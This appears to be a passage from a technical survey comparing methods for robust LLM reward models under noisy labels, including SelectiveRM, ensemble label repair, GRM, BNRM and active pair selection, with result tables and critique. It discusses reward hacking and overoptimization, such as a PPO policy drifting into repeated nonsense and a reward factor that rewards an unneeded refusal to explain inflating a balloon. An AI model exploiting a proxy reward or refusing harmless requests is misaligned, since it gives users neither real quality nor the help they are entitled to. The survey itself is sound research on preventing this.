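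Similar examples can provide more evidence about a label. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SelectiveRM, which matches each example's label with the model's prediction for some example in the same batch. A match gets a high penalty if the two responses have very different hidden states or if the label and the prediction disagree. The method finds the set of matches with the lowest total penalty but covers only part of the batch, ideally a share equal to one minus the flip rate. A flipped label tends to disagree with the predictions for all similar responses, so every match for it has a high penalty, and the method leaves that example out of the update.

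Pan and colleagues compared SelectiveRM with 15 other methods for noisy labels, using three datasets with 20% of the labels flipped. Each label rated a single response as good or bad, and a small network predicted it from the frozen hidden states of an existing reward model. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the clean test labels that the predictions explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
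|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| F-correction, based on estimated flip rates | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Co-Teaching, two networks that select data for each other | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| ILDE, the best of the 15 rivals | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

SelectiveRM did best on all three datasets, but it beat ILDE by much less than it beat ordinary training. It also helped with frozen Qwen and Llama networks of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Correcting for overall flip rates and using a second network to choose the data both brought little improvement. Wrong labels still hurt SelectiveRM, whose R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.376 to 0.308 as the flip rate rose from 5% to 20%.

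These results may not carry over directly to preference pairs, because a response's label in a pair depends on the other response. In the paper's noise estimates, an automatic tool flagged 1 to 6% of the labels in the three datasets used for the comparison, but 39% in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF consists of pairs, and the count of 321,600 examples suggests that the researchers treated each response separately. If so, a good response that lost to a better one counts as bad, and the tool may flag it even though the annotator made no mistake.

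SelectiveRM also assumes that wrong labels differ from the labels of similar responses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when the noise looks like a consistent preference. If annotators generally overrate long answers, similar long answers will have similarly inflated labels, and SelectiveRM will keep those labels.

### Using an ensemble to repair the data

Researchers can also use an ensemble to look for wrong labels before they train the final reward model. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs in different random orders. They defined a pair's preference strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged over the ten models. It was negative for about 25% of the pairs, which means that the models on average scored the rejected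 response higher, even though they had trained on those labels.

To check the method, they had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, but on only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Where the strength was near zero, agreement was 54.4%, close to chance. In one such pair, a user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses asked what kind the user wanted.

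They next divided the training data into ten groups by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation set, models trained on the lowest two groups did worse than guessing, and models trained on the next two were right about half the time. Reversing the labels in the lowest two groups and retraining improved accuracy substantially, so those labels contained useful information but marked the wrong response as preferred.

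The full method reverses the labels that the ensemble's scores most strongly contradict, smooths the ambiguous ones and trains one reward model on the resulting data. Wang and colleagues report that the resulting reward models made reinforcement learning more stable and improved the final policies. The developer does the ten extra training runs only once, and scoring then takes no more compute than with any single model.

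Smoothing also helped on the clearest pairs. A model trained only on the tenth of the data with the highest preference strength quickly reached a training loss near zero while its validation loss rose, apparently because it had learned superficial patterns. Soft labels kept the training loss above zero and improved accuracy considerably. This fits the algebra, which shows that smoothing restrains overconfidence whether or not the labels are wrong.

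The members' disagreement would have been a poor guide to which labels to repair. The standard deviation of their score gaps was high at both the lowest and the highest preference strengths and low in between, so a high value could mean either a wrong label or an especially clear preference. The average gap distinguished wrong labels from clear preferences.

The threshold for reversing labels matters because even a perfect reward model would contradict some honest labels. When the true preference for A is 0.7, 30% of annotators choose B. A negative average therefore doesn't prove that a label is wrong, and reversing all 25% would probably introduce new mistakes among the close pairs. Wu's experiment shows how harmful that could be, since reversing the pairs with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the signal. In the lowest groups of the 2024 study, however, the ensemble contradicted the labels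 rather than merely giving both responses similar scores.

The method also needs members that have not memorized the data. A network that has fitted every flipped label will give each mislabeled pair a positive gap, so the vote will not detect the errors. Scoring each pair only with members that did not train on it would avoid this. Training each member on a random subset of the data would make that possible, so random subsets would be more useful here than they are for averaging scores.

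Errors that all the models share are harder to fix. If all ten models overrate long answers, they may count a label as wrong when the annotator correctly chose a short one. Reversing that label reinforces the bias, and the final model learns it from data that look more consistent. Agreement from GPT-4 is only partly reassuring, because GPT-4 may favor the same kinds of answers. Before reversing labels on a large scale, a developer should have people recheck a sample of those counted as wrong, especially where the two responses differ greatly in length or style.

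## Direct comparisons and the amount of preference data needed

Yang and colleagues compared GRM, which keeps the language head during training, with fine-tune ensembles of three ordinary reward models. The table shows accuracy for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma network, using the mean of the ensemble's scores. The training pairs came from Unified-Feedback, so only the other two tests are unfamiliar:

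| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
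| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The ensemble beat the ordinary model on every test, and GRM beat the ensemble on all but one. With 400,000 training pairs, the differences between GRM and the ensemble are small enough to be due to chance. HHH-Alignment has only about 220 pairs, so GRM's 3-point lead there is about seven pairs. The evidence for GRM is stronger with 40,000 training pairs, where it led by 6.5 points on HHH-Alignment and by 1.6 points, or about 130 pairs, on the 8,000 held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback.

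GRM needed much less data than the ordinary model to reach the same accuracy. With 8,000 pairs it did slightly better than the ordinary model with 40,000 and came within 1.3 points of the ensemble with 40,000 on all three tests. With 40,000 pairs, GRM beat the ordinary model with 400,000 on both unfamiliar tests, though not on Unified-Feedback. Extra pairs from one source seem to help most on tests from that source.

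RewardBench gives a similar picture. These are the average accuracies, using the version of GRM with a linear scoring head:

| Base network and training pairs | Ordinary | Ensemble of three | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.2% | 69.3% | 78.3% |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3% | 76.6% | 79.5% |

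The 69.3% for the Mistral ensemble seems to be a misprint, because its scores on the four parts of RewardBench average 67.9%. With 40,000 pairs, the ensemble was therefore probably no better than a single model. More than half of GRM's lead over the ensemble comes from the reasoning part, where GRM scored 82.5% and the ensemble 59.0%. Scores on that part varied widely with the loss. Label smoothing alone raised an ordinary model's score from 57.9% to 79.7%, while a loss that requires larger gaps for clearer preferences lowered it to 43.6%. GRM also beat the ensemble on the other three parts, by about 6 points on average.

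At 7 billion parameters, GRM trained on 40,000 preference pairs beat the ensemble trained on 400,000. The difference matters because human labeling is slow. At the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assume, labeling the extra 360,000 pairs would take one person more than 14 years of full-time work.

### Under best-of-n and PPO

For the optimization experiments, Yang and colleagues trained the reward models on 20,000 pairs labeled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model, then ran best-of-n on 1,000 new prompts with n up to 405 (a KL divergence of 5 nats). With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the gold score rose by about 1.5 under GRM and 0.5 under the ordinary model. Beyond about 4 nats, the ordinary model's gold score stopped improving or fell. The ensembles did better than the ordinary model, especially when they used the minimum of their members' scores, but not as well as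 GRM.

The methods differed more clearly under PPO. Yang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter policy for one pass over 20,000 prompts, without a KL penalty. The baselines' gold scores began to fall early in training while their proxy scores kept rising, whereas both scores rose together under GRM.

They repeated both experiments with 25% of the labels flipped at random. Most baselines overoptimized more than before, but under GRM the gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards. This is direct evidence that GRM tolerates random label noise better than a plain ensemble of three reward models, at least with 20,000 pairs.

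High accuracy on a benchmark did not guarantee this robustness. With 40,000 pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with label smoothing averaged 72.1% on RewardBench, better than the ensemble. But under best-of-n and PPO, its gold score dropped quickly and it did worse than the other baselines.

The sample answers from PPO are harder to reconcile with earlier work, because Coste and colleagues had found the ensemble's minimum safer than its mean under PPO. When a user asked how to get a kite into the air, the policy trained on the minimum soon produced a long string of repeated nonsense words, while the policy trained on the mean gave sensible advice. This may be because the ensemble members' rewards lacked a common zero for each prompt, which distorts the minimum but not the mean. Yang and colleagues mention no correction for this.

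### How fair was the comparison?

Several choices put the ensemble at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues used three members, although Coste and colleagues had seen noticeably better results with four. Yang and colleagues also set the KL penalty to zero, although the earlier ensembles had needed a small penalty to prevent overoptimization under PPO. This test does show that GRM depends less on the penalty, but a developer can easily add a small one. The PPO results therefore probably exaggerate GRM's practical advantage.

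The ensemble also lacked a variance penalty and separately pretrained members, either of which might have helped. The optimization runs used only 20,000 pairs, and GRM's lead in accuracy was largest on small datasets, so the ensemble might have come closer to GRM with 400,000 pairs.

Tuning may have given GRM a slight advantage. Yang and colleagues show how its regularization weight α affects results on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, two of the tests on which they compare it with the ensemble. If they chose α using those results, GRM's scores on these tests are somewhat too high. GRM also had a two-layer scoring head in the first table, while the ensemble members had linear heads. This probably matters little, because GRM with a linear head did at least as well on RewardBench in three of the four settings and only 0.1 points worse in the other.

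The comparison favored the ensemble, which used about three times as much computation to train and run. The published results also allow a rough comparison at similar training budgets, because training on 40,000 pairs takes 91 GPU-hours for three Gemma models and 94 for one Mistral model. With that many pairs, the ensemble of small Gemma models scored 65.2% on RewardBench, one ordinary Mistral model scored 68.2%, and one Mistral model trained with GRM scored 78.3%. With 400,000 pairs, the scores were 71.0%, 76.3% and 79.5%, in the same order. Gemma and Mistral come from different developers, so the models differ in more than size. Still, the larger model was the better choice among these options, and regularizing it raised the score further.

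The random label flips probably also favored the ensemble, since averaging reduces random errors more than it reduces a consistent bias. Biased labels might hurt both methods, and the experiment can't show which one they would hurt more.

Finally, the ensemble's members had no regularizer, so the comparison changed both the number of models and the training loss. It is a fair test of GRM against the standard ensemble recipe, but it understates what ensembles can do, because a developer could train three GRMs and average their scores.

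These choices don't undermine GRM's advantage in accuracy with limited data. The PPO results are weaker evidence, because a larger ensemble with a small KL penalty might have avoided much of the decline.

### Bayesian non-negative reward modeling

A more recent regularizer gives another comparison with an ensemble of three. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, changed the scoring head instead of adding a text-generation loss. In their method, BNRM, the network turns each response into 1,024 numbers called factors, none of which can be negative. The score is

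r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

where θ_i is the strength of factor i in the response and Φ_i is the weight of that factor for all responses. The weights can't be negative either, so a factor can raise a score or leave it unchanged but can never lower it. The aim is for each response to activate only a few factors, and for the weights of misleading factors such as length to shrink toward zero.

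During training, both θ and Φ are random. For each factor, the network outputs a shape k and a scale λ, and training draws

θ_i = λ_i · [−log(1 − u)]^(1/k_i)

with u a random number between 0 and 1. This produces a Weibull distribution, which covers only positive values. Training draws Φ in the same way and minimizes

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) + η · (KL_θ + KL_Φ)

The KL terms measure how far these distributions are from a fixed prior, an exponential distribution with mean 1. The coefficient η is 0.00001. BNRM increases training time by 7.7% for a 2-billion-parameter model and by 1.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

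The prior cannot keep most factors near zero in the form Duan and colleagues use, although they credit it with doing so. The KL term is smallest when a factor's distribution matches the prior, which has a mean of 1, and it grows without limit as the scale approaches zero. If factors do become zero, the more likely cause is that the scale is produced by a ReLU function, which replaces every negative number with zero. The KL term is also tiny. Even at 1 nat for each of a response's 1,024 factors, it would add only 0.01 to a loss that starts at about 0.69. When Duan and colleagues made η ten times smaller, accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7%, and it was 72.5% at the default.

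Their main experiments used the same training data as Yang and colleagues. Most of their baseline results for Gemma 2B are identical to the ones Yang and colleagues had published, so they don't provide an independent check. The results for Gemma-2 2B, a newer network, are new:

| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 74.5% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 75.7% |
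| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 75.1% | 84.9% | 74.3% | 77.8% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 75.8% | 85.5% | 74.2% | 77.3% |
| 40,000 | InfoRM | 73.9% | 83.9% | 74.6% | 79.2% |
| 40,000 | BNRM | 77.2% | 87.8% | 76.8% | 79.7% |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 76.6% | 86.4% | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 76.9% | 83.9% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 78.9% | 88.2% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| 400,000 | InfoRM | 77.3% | 85.4% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
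| 400,000 | BNRM | 78.8% | 88.2% | 78.2% | 79.5% |

BNRM beat the ensemble on every test at both sizes. GRM was almost level with the ensemble with 40,000 pairs and took a clear lead on three of the four tests only when given 400,000. On the older Gemma network, GRM's lead had been larger with less data. The better base network may explain this difference, since the ordinary model was already 14 points more accurate on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs, leaving less room for improvement. GRM's large advantage on small datasets may therefore not carry over to newer networks.

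Duan and colleagues trained BNRM with a learning rate five times as high as the baselines' (0.00005 versus 0.00001). With Gemma 2B, BNRM's validation accuracy passed 71.75% after a quarter of a pass over the data, while the single-model baselines had difficulty reaching that level after one and a half passes. The higher learning rate could produce much of that difference. Training an ordinary reward model at the same rate would test how much of BNRM's advantage remains.

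The same problem affects the strongest result on small datasets. On RewardBench, BNRM trained on 1,000 pairs matched an ordinary model trained on 20,000. Training on 1,000 pairs, with two passes over the data and 24 pairs per batch, gives only about 83 steps. An ordinary model with a learning rate one-fifth of BNRM's may have barely begun to learn in that many steps.

### BNRM with wrong labels

Duan and colleagues also flipped 25% of the labels at random, but left the ensemble out of these runs. The results for Gemma-2 2B were:

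| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 71.2% | 82.4% | 72.2% | 67.5% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 75.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| 40,000 | BNRM | 74.6% | 86.9% | 74.8% | 80.6% |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 74.5% | 81.9% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 75.2% | 84.4% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| 400,000 | BNRM | 77.4% | 85.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

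With 40,000 pairs, the flipped labels lowered the ordinary model's RewardBench score by 8.2 points, while GRM and BNRM scored slightly higher than they did with clean labels. With ten times as much noisy data, GRM gained almost nothing and lost accuracy on three of the four tests. This doesn't match what the theory of random flips predicts, but it could be chance, since there is only one figure per setting.

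The figures for the older Gemma network are harder to interpret. With 400,000 pairs, GRM scored higher with flipped labels than with clean ones on three of the four tests, including HHH-Alignment (83.3% against 79.8%). Wrong labels are unlikely to have improved the scores. The clean figures match those of Yang and colleagues, so differences between the two groups' training runs may have outweighed the effect of the noise.

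In another test with 40,000 pairs, BNRM kept its advantage as the flip rate rose from 10% to 40%. At 40%, it performed about as well as an ordinary model did at 10 to 20%. The models in this comparison were also trained at different learning rates.

BNRM seems to reduce length bias, which random label flips don't test. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse response has the more attractive style, the correlation between length and score was 0.488 for the ordinary model and 0.123 for BNRM. But BNRM's accuracy on those pairs was only 36.3%, compared with 33.6% for the ordinary model, so it still did much worse than guessing.

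One of BNRM's factors, whose weight was among the 20 largest, responded most strongly to a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Because weights can't be negative, this factor raised the refusal's score. Its weight is probably large because of cases where a refusal was right, but the scoring head can't subtract points when the same phrase is unhelpful.

Duan and colleagues then trained two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. They report that BNRM raised the average score by 12.2 points for one policy and 6.6 for the other. But the averages they print for the starting policies don't match the individual benchmark scores, which give gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the first policy's gain comes from one trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. The second policy did worse on average than those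 trained with four of the five rival methods. In 100 judgments, two human experts preferred the first policy 51 times and its starting version 31 times. None of these tests included a policy trained with an ensemble of reward models.

### Ensembles against other single models

Ono and colleagues came closer to an equal budget by building their ensemble of three from smaller reward models. They also tuned every method using the gold model's win rates. BSPO, their baseline with a single regularized reward model, had a higher win rate than the ensemble in three of the six settings, leading by 12 to 34 percentage points on summarization with the three smallest policies. The ensemble led in the other three, by 19 points on summarization with the largest policy and by 3 and 7 points on AlpacaFarm.

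Neither the ensemble nor BSPO was dependable. On AlpacaFarm, the ensemble's policies did about as well as their starting policies, and BSPO's did worse. These results come mostly from single runs and give no reason to prefer either method in general. They also suggest that GRM's consistent lead over ensembles may not hold for other regularizers or tasks.

In the same study, Ono and colleagues increased the number of training pairs from 116,000 to 2.3 million by generating new responses to the same prompts. Beyond about a million pairs, the reward model overfitted and the resulting policies got worse. New prompts might have helped more than more responses to the old ones.

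Ensembles of regularized reward models remain the least tested option. In the 2024 InfoRM experiments, an ensemble of regularized models clearly beat an ensemble of ordinary ones. This supports regularizing the members, but it doesn't show how much adding members helps once a model is regularized. Duan and colleagues mention that their ensemble members used an L2-regularized loss, which normally discourages large weights, but they don't separate its effect from that of averaging.

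Combining two regularizers in one model did not clearly help. Duan and colleagues added GRM's text-generation loss to BNRM, using Gemma 2B and 40,000 pairs, and the combination was slightly less accurate than BNRM alone on all four tests. The two methods may correct largely the same errors. An ensemble of regularized models could still help, because averaging mainly removes errors that differ between training runs.

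### Choosing which pairs to label

An ensemble might also reduce the amount of data needed by identifying pairs its members disagree about, whose labels should be informative. Gleave and Irving tested this idea in 2022 with 417-million-parameter reward models and human judgments of summaries. At each step, the method drew 16 pairs at random from about 93,000 and selected the most informative one for labeling, up to a total of 4,096 labels.

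They tried two ways of using the ensemble to choose pairs. One chose the pair on which the members' predicted preferences varied most, and the other chose the pair with the response that a randomly selected member rated highest. They also tried choosing the pair whose predicted preference was closest to 50%, which doesn't require an ensemble. Over five training runs, none of these methods did significantly better than choosing pairs at random.

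Gleave and Irving mainly blame the weak link between the ensemble members' disagreement and the model's error. Going from 3 members to 42 raised the rank correlation only from 0.25 to 0.36, so disagreement in the larger ensemble explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Shared pretraining may be the cause. Choosing data by disagreement had helped in about three quarters of the tasks in earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, where the networks did not start from a shared language model.

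Melikidze and colleagues reported better results in March 2026. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote a response, and an ensemble of small scoring networks on a frozen language model predicted each response's score and uncertainty. A selection method then picked two of the 30 responses, and a large language model judged which was better. After labeling about 60,000 pairs this way, the researchers trained a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model on them, and a policy with DPO. These are the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

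| Method | Pair it selects | Reward model, RewardBench 2 | Policy, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain preference | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| DTS | Two responses that may be the best | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst after judging all 30 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| DRTS | One likely good and one likely bad response | +0.312 | +0.127 |
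| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible quality gap | +0.339 | +0.120 |

InfoMax is the method most similar to the one that failed in 2022. It beat random choice by 0.019 for the reward model, but Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as insignificant. It was clearly worse than random for the policy. Both studies therefore found no significant benefit from choosing pairs by uncertainty alone.

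The successful methods looked for large differences in quality. Suppose the ensemble predicts a score gap g between two responses, and let s be the combined uncertainty of their scores. InfoMax and DeltaUCB choose the pairs with the highest values of

InfoMax: σ(g + s) − σ(g − s)

DeltaUCB: σ(g + s)

At equal uncertainty, InfoMax favors pairs with a small predicted gap, while DeltaUCB favors pairs with a large one. With s = 1, InfoMax gives a value of 0.46 to a pair with no predicted gap and 0.10 to a pair with a gap of 3. DeltaUCB gives them 0.73 and 0.98. Labels for pairs with a small gap are more often wrong or arbitrary, so a reward model learns less from them.

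Melikidze and colleagues also had more pairs to choose from, since thirty responses per prompt make 435 possible pairs, and the models that wrote the responses varied widely in ability. Gleave and Irving could only choose among existing pairs of summaries, which may have included few especially useful ones. Their human annotators also disagreed with one another, whereas a single language model's judgments are likely to be more consistent. A method that seeks large gaps might still help with human annotators, because people make fewer mistakes when one response is clearly better.

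The data savings were smaller for reward models than for policies. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. A reward model needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match one trained on a full set selected without the ensemble, a saving of about a third. A reward model trained only on clear pairs could also be poor at fine distinctions, which matter when a policy produces many good answers.

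It isn't clear that the ensemble's disagreement contributed much to these gains. MaxMin ignored the ensemble and did almost as well, though it required the judge to assess all 30 responses. The ensemble may have helped mainly by predicting which responses were good and bad, so that the judge had to assess only two. A single reward model can predict this too. The natural test would be to select the pair with the largest gap predicted by one model, but none of the nine methods in the main comparison did this.

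### An equal-budget experiment

A fair comparison would keep the labels and the total computation fixed and vary the number of models separately from the training loss. The Qwen 3 family is convenient for this because five of its 1.7-billion-parameter models take about as much computation to train and run as one of its 8-billion-parameter models. Researchers could train both the five small models and the single large one with the ordinary loss, then again with GRM's text-generation loss. They could also merge the five regularized models by averaging their weights, to see whether one small model keeps the ensemble's benefit.

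Each system should get the same number of GPU-hours for tuning, including failed attempts, and researchers should choose its settings without using the final test data. The ensembles need a common zero for each prompt and should use both the mean and a variance penalty. Researchers should train each system's policy with several KL coefficients, such as 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, so they can compare the systems at their best coefficients and see how quickly each one fails when the KL penalty is too weak.

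The training data should be sets of 8,000, 40,000 and 400,000 human preference pairs. For each of the two smaller sets, researchers could add one version with 15% of the labels flipped at random and another with the same number flipped only where annotators had preferred the shorter response. Comparing results on these two versions would show how protection against random mistakes differs from protection against a consistent bias. Training the reward models for all four systems five times would take somewhat more than 25,000 GPU-hours at the speeds Yang and colleagues report, most of it for the largest set.

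Researchers would then test the reward models under optimization, using best-of-n and GRPO. The gold model should come from another model family and should not be trained on the same preference data. Because it may still share the reward models' biases, people should also compare a sample of the final answers, and researchers should track length, lists and copied text. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability takes about 800 prompts, but Yang and colleagues used only 100 to compare policies trained with PPO.

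The most informative comparison would be between the single regularized 8-billion-parameter model and the five regularized smaller ones. If the five do better only when labels are flipped at random, their advantage is mostly protection against unstable fitting, and the merged model may provide that with a fifth of the computation for scoring. If they also do better when the flips favor longer answers, the five models must differ in how they learn that bias, and keeping them all could be worth the extra computation.
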